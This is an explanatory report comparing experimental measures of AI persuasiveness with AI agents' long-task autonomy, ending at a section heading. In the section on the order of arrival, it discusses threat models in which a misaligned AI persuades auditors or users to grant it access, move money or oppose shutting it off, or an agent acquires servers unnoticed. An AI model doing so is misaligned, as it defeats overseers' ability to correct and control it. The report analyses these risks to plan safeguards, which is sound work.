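# AI persuasion and autonomous long-task capability: measured trends and how far they can be compared

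## Two kinds of capability and why their order matters

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text. People who study the risks of AI pay particular attention to two of these models' abilities. One is persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do by talking with them. The other is autonomy over long tasks, the ability to use tools to pursue a given goal for hours or days without anyone directing the work. Researchers now measure both abilities, using quite different methods. Comparing the two abilities bears on which will first reach a level at which an AI system could do serious harm.

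To measure persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked British participants online to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a stance on UK policy. Each participant then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader and rated the stance again. The median conversation had six turns and lasted fourteen minutes. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. These were changes in opinion about policies, which may not change how anyone votes.

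For autonomy, a good example is *MirrorCode*, a test that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model must rebuild an existing program so that the copy gives exactly the same output, with no access to the original code or the internet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best AI-written copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Because gotree's code is public, it was probably in the model's training data. But models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised, so Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results.

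The chatbot had to talk to a person, and it succeeded by changing that person. The programming system didn't interact with anyone, and a computer could check its work.

### Persuasion, manipulation and lying

Persuasion means changing what a person believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Writers on AI differ mainly over how much else to include. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) adds building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, and explicitly includes deception.

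There is also some disagreement about whether persuasion requires intent. In ordinary speech, a persuader wants to persuade. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops that requirement for AI, mainly because of a real case. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine went public with his claims. Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone of this, and it is hard to say whether the model "intended" anything. A definition that required intent would therefore leave it unclear whether LaMDA persuaded Lemoine, even though he had plainly changed his mind.

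Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. The study treats deception, which it defines as deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

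Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each fits some familiar cases poorly. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips and nagging do not qualify, because the target will almost certainly notice them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by choosing the more encouraging of two accurate descriptions. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate.

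*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) concedes that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain both. Measuring how far opinions moved in an experiment does not distinguish the effect of good arguments from that of tricks. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", even though they had set out to study manipulation.

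Lying is narrower still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that the most widely accepted definition of lying is asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive the hearer about what is asserted. Someone can therefore persuade without lying, as when a campaigner wins over an audience with only true statistics, or lie without persuading anyone.

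Hiding a plan over weeks or months is a different task from either. A system would have to pursue one aim across many steps, keep track of what its overseers had already seen, and give them an account that stayed consistent as they checked it. A fourteen-minute conversation about policy requires almost none of that. In this respect, hiding a plan for that long is more like rebuilding gotree than winning an argument, and a high score in a persuasion experiment is weak evidence that a model could do it.

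### Agents and thresholds

An agent is an AI model that has tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Surrounding software, called a scaffold, provides the tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

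In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, which may be many times what the agent needs. Gotree is a several-week task by this measure, though the agent finished it overnight. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

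A threshold is a stated level of capability at which a new kind of harm becomes possible or a safeguard becomes necessary. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave an example in an October 2025 interview (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He thought most systems need no special oversight, but an agent with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts probably does. Several AI developers have written thresholds into their safety policies.

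A danger threshold is easier to define for autonomy than for persuasion. An agent either can or cannot copy itself to a new server, at least under given conditions, whereas influence comes in degrees and no single conversation marks the point where it becomes dangerous. Linch proposes four rough levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional, the best humans alive, and a "genuinely superhuman" level above them.

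### Why the order of arrival matters

The concern behind the comparison is misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the classic worry that such a system could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world by itself. They might give it access to a computer system, move money for it, or argue against switching it off. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a more specific target, the people who audit the system.

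Relying on people would also expose the system. Anyone it approached could report it, and most conversations with AI models leave a transcript. A moderately persuasive system would fail often, at a stage when it could do little else. The hopeful view of persuasion coming first is that weak misaligned systems would be caught trying something, and developers might learn that a model had aims of its own while they could still retrain or withdraw it.

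This is reassuring only to the extent that the people targeted would report it. Most dangerous abilities cause damage that is easier to see when they succeed, but successful persuasion can be harder to detect because a convinced person has no reason to complain. Lemoine's case became public because he wanted people to know what he believed, whereas an auditor who had quietly come to trust a model would not draw attention to it.

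AI persuasion may also happen without any deliberate attempt that could be caught. In the same interview, Altman said most thinking about AI safety concerns either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately takes over. He found a third possibility scarier, in which models "accidentally take over the world". Huge numbers of people talk to one model, the model keeps learning from them, and it subtly convinces them of something without intending to. No single transcript would look suspicious. The only sign would be a drift in opinion across millions of people, which would be very hard to attribute to the model. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried, because in his experience as a professor people are "pretty hard to persuade". His objection concerns how large the effects are and how long they last, and experiments can measure both.

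If autonomy comes first, the early signs would appear in access logs, bills and changes to code, and someone would have to look for them. An agent that finds a password or rents a server doesn't need anyone's agreement, so nobody has a chance to refuse. There would be a lot to review, since agents can work alone for long periods. In one of the largest *MirrorCode* tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention. Developers would have to rely on limiting what agents can access and on monitoring them automatically. However, an agent with little ability to persuade could not easily talk developers out of stopping it once they found it.

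The order therefore affects which precautions are most urgent. Rules that stop any one person from granting a model new powers, and independent checks on auditors, help most against a persuasive system that cannot act alone, while tight permissions and good logs are more useful against a capable agent that persuades poorly. The order matters much less if both capabilities reach their thresholds within a few months of each other, because people would have too little time to notice the first and prepare for the second.

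### Altman's prediction of 2023

The best-known forecast about the order is Altman's. In a post on X on 25 October 2023, which Tadepalli reproduces, he wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

A fair test has to specify details that a one-sentence post leaves open, including whom the model must outperform and in what setting. "Superhuman" might mean better than an average person, a professional or anyone alive, and these rungs on Linch's ladder are far apart. The setting matters because a model could beat expert persuaders in a paid experiment and still persuade few people who had never agreed to listen.

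"General intelligence" is the harder half of Altman's prediction to test because it has no agreed measure. Autonomy on long tasks is a reasonable stand-in, with measurements for models going back to 2019, but it is imperfect because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent might far outpace human programmers and still lack the judgement to choose a good research question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes roughly this kind of gap. Evidence that persuasion passed some threshold before long-task autonomy did would therefore support the prediction but not prove it.

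### Four statistical terms

Some of the 48% of opponents who changed sides would have given a different answer the second time anyway, because they reconsidered or clicked carelessly. Researchers account for this with a **randomised trial**, in which a computer assigns participants to groups by chance so that the groups are alike on average, even in characteristics nobody measured. One group has the persuasive conversation, and the control group has one that does not try to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI model about a neutral topic. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the persuasive conversation is the cause. The average difference between the groups is the persuasive effect.

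Researchers report that effect in **percentage points**, which are points on the 0–100 scale. If average agreement is 40 in the control group and 48 in the other, the effect is 8 percentage points. It is also a 20 percent rise, since 8 is a fifth of 40, so the same result can sound small or large depending on the unit. The 8 points are an average change, not the share of people who switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten by 80.

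A **confidence interval** shows how precise an estimate is. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 9.7. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

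Intervals for autonomy can be far wider. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contained few very long tasks. These intervals cover only chance variation. They would not account for the bias if volunteers for a paid study were easier to persuade than other people, or if test tasks were tidier than real work.

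**Exponential growth** means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/d). At the start of 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, used a best measured task length of about five hours and a past trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. A doubling time of four months would have given three doublings and 40 hours. After two years, the length would be about 80 hours if it doubled every six months and 320 if it doubled every four. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Scores on an attitude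 scale can't keep growing exponentially because the scale stops at 100, so a person who starts at 60 can move up by at most 40 points.

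## How experiments measure an AI's persuasiveness

In nearly every study of AI persuasion, researchers ask people what they think, expose them to a persuasion attempt, and then ask again or observe what they do. The studies differ in the kind of attempt, the human persuaders used for comparison, and the unit used to report results, so their numbers can rarely be compared. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues include all the usual parts and are a good starting point.

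### A conversation experiment step by step

Participants join through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant sees a policy stance and answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers is their starting attitude.

Software then randomly assigns the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who is already logged in, or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral topic. Nobody tells participants whether their partner is a person or a machine. The two sides take turns, and the participant may leave after the second turn. Otherwise, the conversation ends after ten turns or when either side has been inactive for four minutes. The platform blocks copying and pasting so that human persuaders cannot paste in text from an AI. Afterwards, the participant answers the same three questions again.

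People who quit before the second rating can distort the result. If a persuader drives away the participants it irritates most, it will look more persuasive than it is. In the first experiment, 5% of participants left without giving a final rating, and fewer left the AI and control conversations than the human ones. The AI's lead stayed above zero when the researchers recalculated it under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

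### The regression

Because the assignment is random, the researchers could simply subtract the control group's average final rating from the AI group's. But people's starting attitudes vary far more than a short conversation moves them, and this variation makes the difference hard to estimate precisely. A regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several factors at once, removes much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues registered theirs publicly before collecting data, which kept them from trying several analyses and picking the most flattering. In the notation of the statistical software R, it reads:

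`post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

- `post` is the attitude after the conversation, and the tilde means "depends on".
- `pre` is the attitude before it. People who start high usually finish high.
- `issue` is the policy stance, one of ten, since some attract more agreement than others.
- `group` is the type of conversation. The control conversation is the reference point, so the number attached to "AI" is the persuasive effect: the gap between AI and control after allowing for everything else in the equation.
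- `attempt` counts the conversations the participant has already had, because people could come back for more.
- `(1 | persuader)` gives each persuader an individual adjustment up or down.
- `(1 | persuadee)` does the same for each participant.

The last two terms mainly affect the confidence interval. In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations. Treating these conversations as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is, since one gifted debater could account for dozens of them. Participants also had repeated conversations, averaging about four each across the three experiments on attitudes (4,055 people and 16,088 conversations).

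### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, with four participants in each group.

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 27, 43, 59, 75 | 50 | 51 |
| AI | 25, 45, 65, 85 | 41, 57, 73, 89 | 55 | 65 |

The AI group finished 14 points ahead, but it also started 5 points ahead. In both groups, a participant who started 20 points higher than another finished 16 points higher, so each point of difference at the start became 0.8 points at the end. The 5-point difference at the start therefore accounts for 5 × 0.8 = 4 points of the final lead, and the persuasive effect is 14 − 4 = 10 percentage points.

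Comparing average changes would give a slightly different answer. The AI group rose by 10 and the control group by 1, a difference of 9. That method counts the full 5-point head start, although high and low ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people answer a second time. With thousands of participants, the groups start almost level and all these methods give nearly the same answer, so the main benefit of the adjustment is a narrower confidence interval.

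The same table shows that the share of people converted can change while the persuasive effect stays the same. If anyone below 50 counts as an opponent, the AI group has two, at 25 and 45. The one at 45 moves to 57, so the AI converted half of the opponents. If that person had started at 35 instead, they would have finished at 49 under the same pattern. The AI would then have converted nobody, but the persuasive effect would still be exactly 10 points. Conversion depends on how many people start just short of the midpoint as well as on how far they move. The AI conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues can therefore have both an average effect of about 14 points and a conversion rate of 48% among opponents.

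Some researchers directly report the share of people who support a policy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, collected answers on a five-point scale and then recorded only whether each person supported the policy. This method doesn't count a move from strong to mild opposition as a change. On one immigration question, AI models raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points compared with a group that had watched an unrelated video. That figure is a difference in the share of people, whereas the 10 points in the worked example are on an attitude scale.

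### Other instruments and their units

An older and cheaper method uses a single written message. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic showed people a claim, then an argument of about 250 words for it, and reported the average shift in their ratings of the claim on a scale from 1 to 7. Its control was an argument against an indisputable fact, such as the freezing point of water, and ratings barely moved, as expected. But people are surer about water than about the ethics of space exploration, one of the topics tested, so this control is probably a poor measure of how far those opinions drift when people answer twice.

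Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had participants debate an opponent for ten minutes and rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Averages of such ratings are questionable because the gap between 1 and 2 may not equal the gap between 3 and 4. The researchers therefore reported odds, the chance that a person ends above a given rating divided by the chance that they do not. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds of higher agreement were 81.2% greater than with a human opponent. An 81.2% rise in odds is a smaller rise in the share of people. If 50% would have ended above some rating after debating a human, the share rises to about 64%, and if 10% would have, it rises to about 17%. Because the study compared GPT-4 with human opponents and had no neutral conversation as a baseline, the figure measures the AI's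 advantage over people, not its total effect.

Quizzes are useful for measuring persuasion because their questions have right answers. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people earned money for correct answers to two-option questions while a persuader argued for one of the options. The study measured the compliance rate, the percentage of answers that matched the persuader's option. This rate includes answers people would have chosen anyway. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, compliance was about 46%, but people taking the quiz alone got about 30% wrong. The model's arguments therefore added roughly 15 percentage points.

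OpenAI has measured persuasiveness using posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Raters score replies written by a model and by forum members without knowing which is which. The model's percentile is the chance that a random reply from the model scores higher than a random human one. The test does not measure whether the original poster changed their mind. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that ratings of how persuasive a message seems may overstate its real effect.

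Other experiments record actions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, so one percentage point is an average of one extra penny per person. That average can rise because more people donate or because donors give more. Another outcome is whether people sign a real petition. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of different AI set-ups on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour, so a large shift on a 0–100 attitude scale is a poor guide to what people will do.

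The cheapest experiments replace the listener with another AI. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue with a small Llama model, which chose among seven stances. They scored how far its choice moved in the desired direction. This method is fast enough to use for training persuaders. The 45 people who reviewed transcripts mostly found the Llama model's changes of mind reasonable, but this does not show that it responds as a typical person would. When Anthropic tried AI judges, the scores did not correlate well with human judgements, possibly because models favour their own arguments or agree too readily.

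To pool such results, researchers usually divide each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point effect becomes 0.2. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies this way. The conversion puts the results in a common unit, but the studies still measure different outcomes, such as a changed quiz answer or a favourable opinion of a health message.

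### What "human level" means

Each experiment also has its own idea of a human persuader.

| Experiment | Unit | Human comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Points on a 1–7 scale | Crowd workers, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer |
| Salvi and colleagues | Odds of higher agreement | Crowd workers on a flat fee, arguing an assigned side |
| Liu and colleagues | Percentage of quiz answers | Crowd workers who earn money by persuading |
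| OpenAI's forum test | Percentile | Unpaid forum members |
| Chen and colleagues | Percentage of people in favour | A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | Points on a 0–100 scale | Five groups, from crowd workers to champion debaters |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Percentage of a £1 bonus | Professional fundraisers on £140 an hour |
| Cheng and You | Gain in an AI listener's stance | None |

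Whether an AI counts as superhuman at persuasion depends on which people it is compared with. The attitude experiments used five groups. The weakest were random crowd workers paid £12 an hour. Another group was the top tenth or so of 1,154 crowd workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. A third was professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The fourth was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy stances and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The fifth was 43 of these debaters, who returned later after coaching. The average effect ranged from 4.7 points for the random crowd workers to 9.7 for the coached debaters. A hypothetical AI with an effect of 7 points would be clearly superhuman compared with the random crowd workers, about level with the canvassers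 and worse than the debaters.

The format of the messages also affects the results. Chen and colleagues compared an AI conversation of about seven turns with a short video. This comparison can help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't separate the AI's skill from the advantage of conversation over video. Even the champion debaters had to type to strangers, and could not compose a reply while waiting for their partner's. A politician speaking in person or a trusted friend might do much better, but none of these experiments tested either.

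### Paid volunteers and guesses about the purpose

Everyone in these conversations had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which makes it less likely that one unusual type of participant produced the result. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, so the data exclude people who would close the chat window at once. It is also hard to get fourteen minutes of attention from someone who isn't being paid.

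Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Randomisation does not remove this problem, because someone who has just heard a case for a policy can tell which answer would count as success, while someone in a neutral control conversation cannot. The measured effect may therefore include some politeness. Comparing AI with human persuaders is safer because both groups can tell which answer is wanted. The usual precaution is to avoid drawing attention to the persuasion, as in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025).

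An experiment from July 2026 suggests that politeness is not the main explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, told some participants exactly what a chatbot would argue, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide its aim. This reduced the average change between the two ratings from 12.6 points to 6.3. If people had been trying to please the researchers, knowing the aim should have increased the change or left it the same. The result isn't conclusive, because some participants may have thought the researchers now wanted them to resist. Measuring real donations offers another check, because politeness then costs participants money.

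### The ceiling on a 0–100 scale

The top of the scale limits the average effect as well as each person's movement. In the invented example, the control group finished at 51 on average, so a persuader that moved everyone to 100 would have a measured effect of about 49 points, and a more persuasive one would score no higher.

Real effects are well below that limit, but some participants do reach it, which shrinks differences between persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's lead over humans at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial favourability and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. They suggest that having less room to move may partly explain the smaller lead at the 75th percentile. People who already accept a case also have less to learn from it, which may also reduce the lead.

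Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing suitable issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, picked their first ten policy stances partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinion to move either way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 issues on which AI had already proved relatively persuasive. That suited their question about disclosure, but the 12.6-point effect they found would probably have been smaller on a random set of issues. A larger effect in a later study is therefore good evidence that models have improved only if both studies used similar issues and their participants started with similar attitudes.

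## AI against human persuaders, 2024 to 2026

Until about 2023, AI systems were at best as persuasive as people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that AI was on average no more persuasive than human communicators. They also cite a 2021 debating system that could not match professional debaters. Anthropic describes an experiment in which messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, persuaded readers about as well as human messages did on subjects such as smoking bans. Since then, researchers have tested newer models against increasingly capable human persuaders.

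### Written arguments

For its 2024 experiment, Anthropic chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as online content moderation, and wrote a claim for each side. Three crowd workers wrote arguments for each of the 56 claims, as did five Claude models. The experiment involved 3,832 people. Among both the smaller and the larger models, each new generation persuaded readers more than the last. The human arguments still had the highest average score, but their lead over the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was small enough to be due to chance.

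This result does not show that the two were equally persuasive, because the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Only three people rated each argument, and most readers moved by one point or not at all on the seven-point scale. The comparison also had biases in both directions. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, which favoured the model. But each model's score was an average over four sets of instructions, which understated what it could do with the most effective set. That set allowed the model to invent facts and sources, so a user willing to deceive people would have got more persuasive arguments from Claude 3 Opus than its average score suggests.

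Linch reports that GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test with posts from r/ChangeMyView. Researchers in Zurich then secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum itself. Linch reports that their accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for how often they changed people's minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor, and the researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI measured how persuasive a reply seemed to raters, while the Zurich team measured whether it changed the original poster's mind. People who post on this forum are also an unusually receptive audience, because they have asked others to change their minds.

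### Debates against crowd workers

Salvi and colleagues tested live debates rather than single messages. They recruited 900 people for 600 debates. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Software chose the topic from 30 American political and social questions and assigned each person a side, so many people had to defend a view they did not hold. Both sides gave an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

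When GPT-4 could see this information, it had an 81.2% advantage in odds over humans who could not (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the information, GPT-4's estimated advantage was 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%), so the data are compatible with no advantage. Humans who had the information did slightly worse than humans who did not, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The original article concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it could use personal information to tailor its arguments. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew part of that claim in September because of a calculation error. The reported p-value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was 0.04, but the correct value was 0.07. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers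 usually require it to be below 0.05. GPT-4 with personal information still beat the human opponents, but the experiment can't show that the information was the reason.

GPT-4's lead was also less impressive than 81.2% sounds. In every other type of debate, people tended to become more attached to the side they had just defended, so GPT-4's lead was over opponents who often pushed people the wrong way. Its lead was not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. However, the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human opponents wrote more, so the experiment may have understated how persuasive the model could be at greater length.

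### Quizzes with money at stake

The human debaters earned a flat fee, so they had little reason to try hard. Liu and colleagues instead paid human persuaders for each answer they swayed, in a 2025 study revised in 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues cite it under Philipp Schoenegger, who shares equal credit). Of the 1,242 participants, 354 acted as persuaders and the others took a ten-question quiz, either alone, with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, software assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

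Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time, a lead of 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude led by 88.6% to 85.1% when arguing for the right answer and by 45.7% to 35.4% when arguing for a wrong one. The lead was probably smaller for right answers partly because people working alone already got most of the questions right, which left less room for any persuader to help.

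Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Its lead shrank mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, the share of answers that followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders had no comparable drop. This suggests that people become harder for a model to persuade once they have caught it giving bad advice, an effect that an experiment with a single conversation would have missed.

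The researchers also tested DeepSeek v3. On the question types used in both experiments, quiz takers followed its advice 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers, where quiz takers followed it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. The human figures came from the earlier experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned between DeepSeek and humans, and the two groups may have differed. Even so, Claude's result does not show that every leading model of the time could persuade better than motivated people.

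### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test, because most voters already prefer one candidate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among the 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

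The American conversations lasted roughly six minutes and seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, though a Trump voter could come away feeling a little warmer towards Harris. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which voters in a real campaign might not know.

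Lin and colleagues compared AI with advertisements, not with human persuaders in conversation. The shift among Trump voters was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Those tests involved different people, candidates and years, so the ratio is only approximate. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing seven leading models and campaign advertisements within the same experiments, on two issues, and the models again had larger effects. The models were considerably more persuasive when arguing for a policy, which was the Democratic position, than when arguing against it. With only two issues, it is hard to know whether this difference is due to the models, the participants or the policies.

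### The meta-analysis of December 2025

Hölbling and colleagues pooled the evidence and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. They searched five databases for studies up to 22 May 2025 and found 112 separate records. Only seven studies compared AI and human persuasion directly and reported enough data to use. These had 17,422 participants and gave twelve comparisons, including those of Salvi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

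The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a half-point advantage for AI, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of humans to about 2 points in favour of AI. Results differed a good deal between studies, and the researchers estimated that 76% of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance.

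The model used, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic each explained little of these differences alone, but together they explained 82% of the real variation. In this combined analysis, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

Hölbling and colleagues warn that this combined analysis may fit the quirks of a small data set. The analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve results, and the studies did not vary the three factors (model, format and topic) independently. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every comparison with Claude used conversations. Only the four GPT-4 comparisons included both formats, but their conversations were about politics and their single messages were about health. The analysis also implied that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than GPT-4 after accounting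 for format and topic, which is hard to believe and may result from the same problem. The evidence that results vary widely is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why they vary.

The average also reflects an older generation of AI. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly half of the participants came from a single study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with standard campaign practice. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the running average initially favoured humans, then moved towards zero. This could be because models improved or because later studies used formats that suited models better.

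### Champions and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues released the first large test of AI against expert persuaders in June 2026 and later revised it. Their four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. On policy issues, the researchers told the models to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

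They also tried to give people the best chance of winning. A three-week tournament of 9,475 conversations selected the best crowd workers. The 56 debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions, and had competed for nearly nine years on average. Every other group had to argue the policy stances that the debaters had chosen. The top four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

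The AI models beat all four groups. Effects and leads in the table are in percentage points on the 0–100 attitude scale.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Conversations | Human effect | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
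| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

Adding a human group's effect to the AI's lead over that group gives an effect of about 13 points for the AI, roughly one and a half times that of the elite debaters. Selecting the best crowd workers raised the human effect by about half, to the level of experienced canvassers, even though the workers had no professional background. Selection, training and money therefore mattered, but none of them closed the gap with the AI.

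The AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy issues and was statistically significant on each. A model has an obvious advantage when persuading with facts, but the AI also led by 6.0 points over the 71% of human conversations in which the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions. These conversations were no more persuasive than the human conversations based on facts.

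### Coaching and the best individuals

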